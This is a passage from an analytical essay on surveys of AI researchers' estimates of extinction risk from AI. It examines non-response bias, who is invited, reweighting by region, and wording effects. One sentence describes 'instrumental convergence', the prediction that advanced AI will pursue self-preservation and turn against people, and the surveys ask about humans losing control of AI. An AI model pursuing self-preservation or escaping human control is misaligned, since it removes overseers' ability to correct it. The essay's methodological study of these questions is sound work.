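Drop-out is the only source of bias that the 2023 data nearly rule out. Of the 2,778 respondents, 2,650 (95%) finished. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the 5% who dropped out were the least concerned respondents, and the next least concerned 5% skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. Grace adds that if the subject of extinction put people off taking the survey, it should also have made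 them quit when they reached it. This inference is weaker, because someone who has already spent 15 minutes on a paid questionnaire has good reason to finish it, but might still have deleted an email they knew was about extinction.

Drop-out was a more serious problem in 2022, when 536 of 738 respondents (73%) finished the survey. The "extremely bad" question was answered by 559, probably because most of the others had stopped before they reached it. Of those 559, 48% were concerned. If the other 179 had all been unconcerned, the share would have been 36%, slightly below the 38% of 2023. Drop-out in 2022 could therefore explain the entire apparent fall in concern between the two years, but only in that extreme case or one close to it.

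Grace and colleagues also compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, looking up each person's gender, region, citations, employer and the year they began a doctorate. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations answered at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%. Their abstract describes most groups as responding at similar rates, which understates these differences.

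Unequal response rates bias the result only if the groups also differ in opinion, and most of them didn't differ much. Established researchers were less likely to answer, as Mitchell suspected, but 59% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents, so more answers from them would hardly have changed the overall figure. Respondents in industry and academia had the same median of 5% on the extinction questions. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about one in ten of either sample. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their underrepresentation makes the survey understate concern, if anything.

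However, public records do not show researchers' opinions. The demographic comparison could look the same even if sceptics of every age, country and employer were half as likely to reply as their worried colleagues. The views reported for highly cited authors also come only from those who answered, and Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was not one of them.

The *FAQ* relies most on a comparison of respondents by their interest in the subject. Grace concedes that people who work professionally on existential risk from AI are probably more likely to take part, and reports that a few wrote in to make sure their colleagues had received an invitation. To check whether such people account for the result, she looked at respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the topic had come up in conversation a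 few times at most. Their median probability for an extinction-level outcome was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. The median was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject.

This makes it very unlikely that enthusiasts produced the median. They can't account for all of the 38% either, because only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of those respondents were concerned, removing them would leave about 31% of the rest concerned.

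The respondents who had thought little about the subject may not be representative of all researchers who have thought little about it. A researcher who has never considered superintelligence may still feel vaguely uneasy about AI, or vaguely impatient with talk of its future, and either feeling could influence whether they open an email about "the future of AI progress". Comparing respondents with one another cannot reveal this effect. From the same figures, Christiano concluded that most of these researchers have not considered the question seriously, so their answers record an intuitive reaction. He thought this was a bigger problem than non-response, and it would remain even if everyone responded.

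In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could quickly explain why, and twelve did. One said, among other reasons, that they didn't want such research to build support for slowing AI down, and another didn't want it to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace suggests that reasons of this kind might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts it is that many. If 10% of the 2023 non-respondents were unconcerned people who declined on principle and the other 90% resembled the respondents, the true share of concerned researchers would be 35% instead of 38%. But the twelve explanations can't establish the 10%, because they came from volunteers, and even in a random sample two out of twelve would be compatible with anything from 2% to almost half. Grace also points out that people who say they lack time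 might have found it if the subject had seemed more pressing.

### The lower response rate of 2024

AI Impacts sent 19,874 emails in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies, so the range of possible results is wider. Of those who answered the question, 51% gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance. If that share holds for everyone who replied, the share among all those invited could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. The calculation is rough because AI Impacts invited some people by mistake, and Portfolio reports how many of them replied but not how many were invited.

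The fall in the response rate doesn't show that the bias grew. If the ratio between concerned researchers' response rate and everyone else's was the same in 2023 and 2024, the error is about the same in both years and largely cancels out when we compare them. So even critics of a survey's headline figure can often accept its trend.

The rise between the 2023 and 2024 waves is small enough that a slight change in who took part could explain it. Grace and colleagues found that 47%, 51% and 41% of respondents to the three extinction questions gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023. Weighted by the number of answers, the combined share was about 47%, compared with 51% in 2024. If nobody changed their mind, the ratio $r$ would need to have grown by a factor of about 1.2 to produce the whole rise. About a quarter fewer people answered in 2024, so a shift of that size would not be surprising.

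### Asking the people who did not answer

Someone could measure $r$, the ratio of concerned researchers' response rate to that of other researchers, by putting the same question to a random sample of non-respondents and following up far more persistently than anyone could with 18,000 people. In the 2023 case, the overall share is 15% of the respondents' figure plus 85% of the non-respondents' figure. If 38% of the non-respondents were concerned, the critics would be wrong about this question. If only 20% were, the overall share would be about 23%, the same as when concerned researchers are twice as likely to answer.

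The sample needn't be large. If everyone in it replied, 300 answers would give the overall share to within about four percentage points. Some people wouldn't reply, so some uncertainty would remain. Suppose AI Impacts approached 500 non-respondents and 300 answered, of whom 20% were concerned. With no assumption about the other 200, the overall share would lie between 16% and 50%, apart from sampling error. That range is wide but much narrower than 6% to 91%, and recruiting another 3,000 volunteers in the usual way would narrow the range far less.

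Getting 300 of 500 reluctant researchers to answer would be hard. Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails urging 28 non-respondents to answer, and three did. In the *FAQ*, Grace says that paying some respondents much more is one way to estimate the remaining bias. lilly had similarly proposed sampling about 4,000 people and offering each $100. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, the response rate fell. A questionnaire as short as Vickers and colleagues' ten-second one might work better, since a follow-up on non-response needs only one question about risk.

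People recruited with extraordinary effort might answer less carefully than people who agree at once. Survey practitioners had worried about this for at least four decades without settling it when Olson, Feng and Witt (2008) reviewed the research in *When do nonresponse follow-ups improve or reduce data quality*. A researcher who gives in to a fifth reminder may type 0% or 5% to be rid of the question. If the follow-up found less concern among non-respondents, impatience could explain some of the difference.

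It is too late for a follow-up to the 2023 or 2024 survey, because differences between the two groups would be mixed with changes in opinion since then. A useful follow-up would have to be part of a new survey wave and go out within weeks of the main invitation.

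## Who is invited: countries, institutions and fields

Even if every author on AI Impacts' 2023 list had replied, the survey would have measured only those authors' opinions. Calling them "AI experts" in an assessment assumes that experts who are not on the list hold similar views.

### Who is missing from a list of conference authors

Researchers in any country can be on the list, but many have little reason to publish at the six venues it draws on. Computational linguists have their own conferences, and Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of that field with a target population of 6,323. Specialists in computer vision and robotics also present much of their work elsewhere. All six venues publish in English, so the list excludes researchers who write only for Chinese-language journals, even eminent ones.

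The list includes company staff only if they publish, so it may omit engineers whose work is confidential, such as those who test a company's largest model for dangerous abilities.

AI Impacts did not set out to invite experts from other fields, though some of its questions require their expertise. In 2023, 73% of respondents said that AI helping dangerous groups to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Biologists know better than machine-learning researchers how hard it is to turn a design into a working virus. Security scholars are better placed to judge whether armed forces would hand decisions to machines. Economists and lawyers are better placed to judge whether competition or regulation would shape what companies build. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that influence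 AI's course.

It is unclear whether inviting these fields would change the result much. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, specialists in nuclear and biological risk gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI specialists gave 3%. The groups were small, and the confidence interval for the AI specialists runs from about 0.5% to 10%.

When Grace's team invited researchers from six venues instead of two, forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from the old and new venues differed by only about three months. But the published table compares forecast dates, not probabilities of harm, so it is weaker evidence that the two groups agree about the danger.

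### Where respondents studied and where they work

Researchers usually classify respondents by the region of their first degree, which they can look up online. The 2023 figures cover the 1,609 people whose region is known and who answered the question about when HLMI will arrive. The 2019 figures come from *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues' survey of ICML and NeurIPS authors.

| | Asia | Europe | North America | Elsewhere |
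|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree, 2019 respondents | 39% | 29% | 27% | 5% |
| First degree, 2023 respondents | 39% | 31% | 26% | 4% |
| Workplace, 2019 respondents | 12% | 33% | 54% | 2% |

Asia is the best represented region by first degree but a distant third by workplace. At least two-thirds of the 2019 respondents who had studied in Asia must have worked somewhere else. Few respondents worked in Asia because the conferences had few authors based there, not because researchers there ignored the invitation. In a random sample of non-respondents, 12% worked in Asia too. The balance may have been different at the six venues used in 2023, but a respondent with a degree from Beijing could still have spent ten years in California.

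First degrees are also an imperfect guide to where people come from. Zhang and colleagues warn that earlier research found an error rate of up to 20% when first degrees were used to infer nationality. Such errors tend to make differences between groups look smaller. If a fifth of the people in each of two groups belonged in the other, a true gap of 15 percentage points in their opinions would look like a gap of nine. The error is probably smaller for regions than for countries, because someone born in China who studied in Singapore still counts as Asian.

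In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who had studied in North America. In 2023, those who had studied in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than respondents from all other regions combined. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2019, but they ask anyone citing it to add that it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of characteristics they tested. Still, the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appears in all four surveys.

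The regional difference in perceived danger is harder to interpret. On the 2023 extinction questions, the median answer was 10% among respondents who had studied in Asia and 5% among those from Europe and North America. But when respondents divided 100% among five outcomes of HLMI, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in every region. On that question the Asian group was, if anything, more hopeful than the North American group. Its median was higher for "extremely good" outcomes (15% versus 10%) and lower for "on balance bad" outcomes (10% versus 15%).

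Expecting HLMI sooner cannot easily explain this. Everyone answering the five-outcome question had to assume that HLMI would exist, so that question should have produced the higher figure for disaster. Respondents' preference for round numbers may be part of the explanation, because it can turn a small difference in opinion into medians of 5% and 10%, as it probably did between the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

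Respondents from industry and academia gave the same medians for the bad outcomes, and those from industry were slightly more hopeful about the good ones. Grace and colleagues do not give the size of either group. In 2019, 80% of respondents worked in academia and 35% in industry, so at least 15% worked in both. "Industry" also includes everything from leading AI companies to the data teams of banks. The equal medians are therefore poor evidence about the views of the few hundred or few thousand people who build the most advanced systems.

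### Correcting the mix

When a sample contains too many people from one region, survey researchers can reweight it. They calculate the result separately for each group and then combine the groups in the proportions of the population they care about:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_g W_g\, s_g$$

Here $s_g$ is the share of respondents in group $g$ who are concerned, and $W_g$ is that group's share of the population.

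In a hypothetical sample, 70% of respondents are from region A and 30% are from region B. If 35% of those from region A and 50% of those from region B are concerned, the share for the whole sample is 0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 50% = 39.5%. If the population is 40% region A and 60% region B, the reweighted share is 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 50% = 44%. The correction of 4.5 points is the change in region B's weight (30 points) multiplied by the gap in opinion (15 points). Whatever the weights, the result must lie between 35% and 50%.

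The median of a mixed group always lies between the medians of its parts. No matter how an assessment weighted the 2023 survey's respondents from Asia, Europe and North America, their combined median on the extinction questions would stay between 5% and 10%.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because each respondent from region B now counts double. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error in the example would grow from about three points to nearly four. Reweighting also assumes that the respondents from region B resemble the region's other researchers. Suppose half of B's conference authors are concerned but only a quarter of all its researchers are. The true share for the whole population would then be 29%, and reweighting would have moved the estimate further from it, from 39.5% to 44%.

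This could happen with Asia, since many of the people who represent it have moved abroad, and all of them publish in English at international venues. Grace and colleagues regard the similar answers from different regions as robust evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk. The similarity is good evidence about researchers on the same international conference circuit, but much weaker evidence about researchers outside it.

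Too few respondents came from most of the Global South for reweighting to help much. Only 72 of the 1,609 had studied outside Asia, Europe and North America. Even a random sample of that size would give the share of concerned researchers only to within about 12 percentage points, and it would be too small to compare countries such as Nigeria and Brazil.

### Asking people in China

The available surveys of people in China don't show whether the conference authors are typical, because they cover other people or other questions. Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, surveyed Chinese scholars and practitioners from various fields about whether developing strong AI, usually understood as machines with general, human-like intelligence, is feasible and necessary. The answers don't show how likely respondents think a catastrophe is, since a researcher could answer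 yes to both questions and still give catastrophe a 10% chance.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) draws on the same 2019 survey as *Forecasting AI Progress* and compares researchers who took their first degrees in China with those who took them in the United States. Each respondent rated the importance of five governance challenges, chosen at random from a list of 13. The comparison is direct because both groups were asked the same questions, but it concerns priorities, and all the respondents came from the international conferences.

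Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Eighty per cent agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society. Among the risks of AI, the students worried most about surveillance, then misinformation, then existential risk. They worried more about nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics than about AI. The respondents were students, not researchers. Expecting more good than harm does not mean they were unworried about AI, and the same is true of the optimists in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

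*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reviews what officials and scholars in both countries have written. It describes the Chinese scholars who have voiced existential concerns as an "influential minority". That may well be right, but a review of published statements cannot show whether the minority is 5% or 45%. None of these studies can settle whether researchers working in China would give the same median, 10%, as conference authors who studied in Asia.

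### Authors, summit guests and a lecture audience

Two surveys from early 2026 produced far larger differences than any between regions.

| Population | Date | Answers | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues | October 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similar from future AI advances, with no deadline | 5% |
| Guests at a summit on existential security | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
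| Audience at a Harvard book talk, before the talk | March 2026 | 89 | Extinction or similar from future AI advances, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% range |

The summit brought together leading figures in AI safety and the wider community studying threats to humanity's survival. Its organisers surveyed them beforehand and published the answers of the 59 who consented. The mean answer was 34%, and the middle half ranged from 14% to 50%. The lowest answer, 5%, equalled the median among conference authors in 2023.

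The question did not mention AI, so guests could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic in their estimates. One wrote that most of their probability of extinction came from events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The estimate for AI alone may therefore be below 25%. The 2100 deadline should also have lowered the answers relative to the authors' question, which had no deadline. Several guests commented on the meaning of "disempowerment", and one put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

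The organisers acknowledged that most people who work on existential risk have already concluded that it deserves attention. A critic argued that the organisers had also invited guests partly because they shared a particular outlook, which accounts for perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. If so, the 25% median is not a reliable guide even to safety specialists' opinions.

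The Harvard audience had less professional interest in the subject and gave higher estimates. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, present the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares and the moderator, the Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin, analysed the answers of 89 people who completed a questionnaire before and after the event. Half of them worked outside academia, 15% were retired, and eight were faculty members or academic researchers.

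Kestin and Soares took their question from AI Impacts but told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, which rules out some ways of averting a disaster. The audience also had to choose one of seven ranges instead of typing a number. The middle option, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which may have attracted people with no firm opinion. After the talk, the median rose to the 60–80% range.

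*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who already knew the arguments well gave much the same estimates before the talk as people who did not. The 25 people affiliated with academia also did not differ significantly from the other 64. Whatever brought people to the lecture seems to have mattered more than what they knew about the subject, though these groups are small.

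One question on the Harvard form also appeared, with identical wording, in two other surveys. It used the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The difference in dates alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points between two groups at the same university.

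Time may explain more of the gap between the conference authors and the two groups from 2026. AI Impacts' general version of the extinction question had a median of 10% by December 2024, twice the 2023 figure. If it had doubled again by early 2026, which nobody has shown, it would have been 20%, still below the summit's 25% and far below the Harvard range. The wording also differed, so the surveys cannot show exactly how much of the remaining gap comes from who was surveyed. But changing who is invited can clearly raise the median more than reweighting countries can.

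### Whose opinion a global assessment should report

The usual case for asking machine-learning researchers is that they know how the technology works and how fast it has improved. They may not know the arguments about extinction, however. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. It is a central part of the case that AI might turn against people. A researcher who has considered the prediction may have good reasons to reject it, but one who has never met it cannot have weighed it. (Some of the other 79% may know the idea without the name.)

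People who have studied the risk know the arguments, but many chose the work because they were already worried, so a survey of them alone would partly reflect who enters the field. Vickers and colleagues raised the same objection to surveying narrow groups of specialists in other sciences. AI Impacts' own data are inconsistent on how much difference close attention to the subject makes. Grace and colleagues report in an appendix that 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of superhuman machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. But another table in the same appendix gives both groups a median of 5%. Both results cannot be right, because if 71% of a group answered above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%.

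An assessment could instead assemble a panel from several fields, on the grounds that extinction is not a question for machine-learning researchers alone, just as the effects of a pandemic are not a question for virologists alone. The choice of how many people to take from each field can then determine the result. The 2023 authors gave a mean of 16.2%, and the summit guests gave 34%. If we ignore the differences between their questions, a panel with nine authors for every guest would have a mean of 18%, and one with equal numbers would have a mean of 25%.

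Representation also matters to an intergovernmental body, because governments are unlikely to accept people who mostly work in North America and Europe as "the experts". The United Nations has run an expert poll of its own. But it isn't obvious how to weight countries fairly. Weighting them by their number of AI researchers would give China and the United States most of the influence. Weighting them by population would give a lot of influence to countries with few specialists, and weighting them equally would make each researcher's opinion count for more in countries with fewer researchers. Each rule is reasonable, depending on whether the survey is meant to represent the profession, the world's peoples or their governments.

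The choice of population should depend on the claim. The conference list is the best of these populations for showing whether concern about extinction is common among people who do AI research, provided that the text calls them authors at six leading venues and gives the year. The summit and Harvard figures cannot support that claim. For claims about experts worldwide, the conference list is not adequate evidence either.

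An assessment that makes a claim about experts worldwide would do better to report groups separately than to pool them, which requires deciding how much weight each group should get. It could put the same question, in the same month, to separate samples of conference authors, company staff, specialists in security and biology, and researchers in countries that the conferences barely reach. With 300 answers from each group, it could estimate the share of concerned people in each to within about six percentage points, not counting any error from non-response.

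## How wording changes the answer

Asking every group the same question would make the groups comparable, but whoever commissions the survey still has to choose the question. Randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question can show how much that choice matters. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the versions they saw. Earlier waves of the AI Impacts survey had shown that researchers' answers were sensitive to wording, so Grace and colleagues built several such comparisons into the 2023 wave.

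### A narrower event with a higher probability

The three versions of the 2023 extinction question differ by only a few words.

| Version | Cause | Deadline | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 47% | 2.7 points |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 51% | 3.8 points |
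| 100-year | "future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% | 3.8 points |

(In one place Grace and colleagues describe these respondents as giving a "greater than 10%" chance. That must be a slip, because a version with a median of 10% can't have had 51% of its answers above 10%.)

The share is six points lower with the 100-year deadline than without it, a gap that would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. This isn't a framing effect, because the deadline changes the event respondents are asked about, and consistent respondents should give lower answers. The gap is fairly small, which suggests that most respondents who give the outcome a 10% chance are not thinking only of the distant future.

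The loss-of-control version should have lowered the share too. If people's inability to control advanced AI causes extinction, then AI advances have caused it. The general version also covers other routes, such as a war in which governments keep full control of their AI weapons and use them to destroy each other. For any one respondent, then,

$$P(\text{extinction through loss of control}) \le P(\text{extinction through AI advances})$$

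Anyone who consistently gives the narrower event at least a 10% chance must also give the broader event at least 10%. If everyone answered consistently, the share of respondents giving at least 10% couldn't be higher for the narrower event, but it was 51% for the narrower event and 47% for the broader one.

Sampling error might explain this. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.47 \times 0.53}{1321} + \frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{661}} \approx 0.024$$

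or 2.4 points, so a gap of four points is about 1.7 standard errors. Two groups with identical opinions would differ by at least that much roughly one time in ten, or a little less often with the unrounded 51.4% that Grace and colleagues gave in their preprint. By the usual standard of one in twenty, the gap does not exceed sampling error.

But this test is lenient, because it compares the result with equal shares. If respondents think loss of control is only one of several dangers, its share should have been clearly below 47%, and chance would almost never turn a true five-point deficit into a four-point lead. In the 2022 wave, the median answer was also higher for the loss-of-control version (10%) than for the general one (5%), though only about 150 people answered each. The narrower wording therefore probably raises answers by a few points.

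This resembles the conjunction fallacy, an error in which people judge a detailed scenario more likely than a general one that includes it, perhaps because they can picture the detailed one more easily. "Future AI advances" doesn't bring any particular disaster to mind, whereas "inability to control" does. Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, and some might have revised their answers if they had seen both.

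### Dates that differ by decades

Wording has a much larger effect on when researchers expect HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists such effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys, and Grace and colleagues found them in every survey wave they report.

The 2023 survey asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats collect three points on the same curve of probability over time. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, among the 875 people who gave years, and after 34 years, in 2057, among the 837 who gave probabilities.

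The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers. The question format changed the forecast by 17 years, more than the 13 years the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023.

Grace and colleagues do not explain the difference. Respondents may take hints from the numbers in the question. Someone who has to name a year for a 90% chance must imagine HLMI as nearly certain, while someone who sees only "10, 20 and 40 years" may spread moderate probabilities across them. Many of those asked for probabilities may also have given less than 50% even at 40 years. Their 50% date would then come from the fitted curve, and they might not recognise it as their own opinion.

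Asking about occupations instead of tasks produced a larger gap, of about 70 years. Separate random groups estimated when machines could outdo human workers at every task (HLMI) or in every occupation. The estimated date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks (1,714 answers) and 2116 for occupations (774 answers).

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. Respondents again seem to have been inconsistent, this time by far more than sampling error could explain. They put the date for occupations 77 years after the date for tasks in the 2016 survey and 104 years after it in the 2022 survey. For the December 2024 wave, Portfolio reports 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, a gap of 56 years.

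Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but the two questions differ in more than one word. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. People in the occupations group first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Having just thought of such a job, they may have given a later date for all jobs. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of the tasks group the same questions about particular jobs first.

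The team also estimated a date indirectly, by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance during their time in it and extending that pace into the future. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for tasks and far from the 93 for occupations. This only mildly supports the earlier date, because a projection for one area, such as speech recognition, does not show when machines could do everything.

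Some changes of wording make little difference. The team asked respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half of them finding and reducing bias in AI models as an extra example of such research. The two groups gave practically the same answers.

### Odds of "1 in X"

The largest wording effect on estimates of AI risk appears in the public's answers. According to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, the institute surveyed college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, in 2022 on some of the questions from a forecasting tournament held at the same time. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the institute's 2023 report by Karger and colleagues, compared graduates' answers to two ways of asking.

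AI Impacts describes an unusual version of the question, in which respondents first read examples of rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. They then gave their own estimate as "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of graduates who answered the other version. A full six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, which would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

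This procedure changes both the answer format and the information respondents see. A request for a percentage suggests whole numbers from 0 to 100, so a person who thinks the chance is tiny may type 1%. The "1 in X" format lets that person be more precise. The lightning example, however, may pull answers towards its own odds, whatever the respondent thought before. The comparison can't show whether the format or the examples caused the drop. If the format did, the low estimates may be closer to what people believe, but if the examples did, the low estimates may be no better than the high ones.

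If AI researchers reacted in the same way, the group that gives catastrophe at least a 10% chance could nearly disappear when a survey asked for odds. Grace gives several reasons to doubt that they would. In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, she points out that someone whose real guess is 0.0001% would naturally round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Many researchers also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it is hard to believe that they were trying to enter a tiny number. She adds that the effect is extreme and, to her knowledge, has been observed only once. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training may make them less susceptible to it.

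Her point about rounding rules out the idea that the 5% median reflects tiny probabilities rounded up, but it assumes that respondents already have a guess in mind before they see the question. If many of them form one on the spot, a different format could lead them to a different number without any rounding.

The argument from the researchers' training is weaker. The same researchers gave dates 17 years apart depending on the question format. About 200 of the 2,752 people who answered the timing questions said HLMI or another milestone was less likely to arrive by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Still, doubling the time until a predicted date is a much smaller error than changing a probability by a factor of a million.

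Grace also argues that if examples of rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, those who had thought longest about AI risk would give the lowest, because they would have come across such examples. In 2023 those respondents gave similar or higher estimates. However, Grace and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that people who are already worried are more likely to keep thinking about the subject. That could hide any downward effect of reflection.

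A randomised trial among researchers would provide stronger evidence than these arguments. AI Impacts could divide the people who receive the general version into four groups. Half would answer with a percentage and half with "1 in X", and a random half of each would first read the examples of rare events. This would separate the effect of the format from that of the examples. With 1,321 answers, as in 2023, comparing one half with the other would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of eight percentage points in the share of researchers who answer at least 10%, and would almost certainly detect an effect as large as the one among college graduates.

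The trial could not show which answers are better. Grace makes the same point about the original experiment. A follow-up could help by showing respondents both formats, pointing out any contradiction and asking which answer they stand by.

### Extinction, disempowerment or something milder

The question combines human extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a reader could not separate the two even if every format produced the same number. A respondent who answers 10% may think there is no chance of extinction. Among those who saw the general version in 2023, the share who give literal extinction at least a 10% chance could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 47%.

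In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace says there is some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the total. She cites respondents' written comments and her impression that AI researchers commonly express more concern about other issues.

"Disempowerment" is also open to interpretation. One of the eleven scenarios in the 2023 survey was that near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless. Grace and colleagues report that 47% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Some respondents may have counted permanent economic powerlessness as severe disempowerment, and others reserved the term for something close to enslavement. Because the question includes the word "similarly", respondents also have to judge which losses are as bad as extinction, and they may well disagree about that even when they agree about what AI will do.

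The distinction between "extinction" and "disempowerment" matters for policy because the two outcomes may have different causes. Grace notes that each word may bring a different set of causes to mind. Someone worried about engineered viruses would want controls on biological research, but those controls would do nothing to stop people gradually handing decisions over to machines.

Separate versions of the question for extinction and disempowerment, again assigned at random, would show how much each contributes to the combined estimate. But if naming a specific danger raises people's estimates, as the loss-of-control version seems to have done, the two means could add up to more than the mean for the combined question.

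### Estimates that assume HLMI will exist

The "extremely bad" question has a different ambiguity, because respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a probability $h$ of ever existing. Let $a$ be the probability of an extinction-level outcome if it does exist, and $b$ the probability if it never does. The overall probability is

$$p = ha + (1 - h)b$$

A respondent who thinks only HLMI is dangerous sets $b$ to zero. If that person gives HLMI an 80% chance of existing and a 10% chance of ending in disaster if it does, their overall probability of disaster is 8%. Their answer therefore reaches 10% only when the question assumes HLMI. Removing that assumption should reduce the share of respondents who answer at least 10%, unless respondents see a lot of danger in weaker AI.

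In 2023 the camp was larger without the assumption, and the mean was 16.2% instead of 9%. Since $ha$ can't exceed $a$, HLMI accounts for at most nine of the 16.2 points, so at least 7.2 points, more than two-fifths of the total, would have to come from futures in which HLMI never exists, including those where weaker AI destroys humanity first. A few respondents may believe that, but it is unlikely to be the average view.

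The layout of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Respondents weighed the "extremely bad" option against four others, two of them good, but the extinction question stood alone, and about half of the respondents had rated the eleven worrying scenarios before they reached it. Nearly everyone answered both questions, so the comparison wasn't randomised and can't show whether the layout, the order or the assumption made the difference.

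Grace and colleagues say the answers to the two kinds of question are close. They suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined involved extinction or something similar. This interpretation fits the medians but not the means.

### Which claims about camps survive

Under all four 2023 wordings, more than a third of respondents gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance, and at least half gave it 5% or more. The lowest share at the 10% threshold was 38%, with a margin of error of about two points. Writers can make either claim without choosing a preferred wording, as long as they describe the outcome in full and apply the claim only to those who answered.

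A majority of respondents gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance only when the question asked about losing control of AI, and that result's margin of error extends below half. The data therefore don't support the claim that most respondents put the risk at 10% or higher. They also don't show that researchers fear losing control of AI more than they fear AI in general. Whether respondents who studied in Asia gave higher estimates depends on which question is used.

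The direction in which a forecast date moves is sometimes more reliable than the date itself. Researchers clearly came to expect advanced AI sooner between 2022 and 2023. The forecast moved 13 years closer for tasks and 48 years closer for occupations, and even the question format that produced later dates for HLMI gave a shorter wait than the combined 2022 forecast. The change between 2016 and 2022 is less clear, because the date for tasks moved one year closer while the date for occupations moved 26 years further away.

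The dates in these surveys don't show how many researchers hold a given view. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the year when the respondents' average probability reaches 50%, which may not be the year by which half of them expect it. Even a correct count of those who expect HLMI before 2050 would probably depend heavily on whether the survey asked for years or for probabilities.

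The claims about 38% and 5% have held up across the four wordings that AI Impacts has tried on researchers, but all four ask for a percentage. Until someone asks researchers for odds, an assessment should say that these are the shares who gave such answers "when asked for a percentage".

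## Surveys that ask for agreement instead of a probability

Agreement-scale questions, in which respondents pick an option such as "agree" or "weakly disagree", seem well suited to counting how many people hold each view. Respondents group themselves by the option they pick, so nobody has to choose a probability cut-off afterwards.

The format also lets respondents answer without inventing a number. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80% and others called it low, but some replied that far too little is known to give an estimate. Those who gave no estimate might still have been able to say whether they found the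 outcome plausible.

An agreement scale doesn't remove the cut-off, though. It hides it in a word like "plausible", and each respondent decides what the word means.

### The 2022 survey of language researchers

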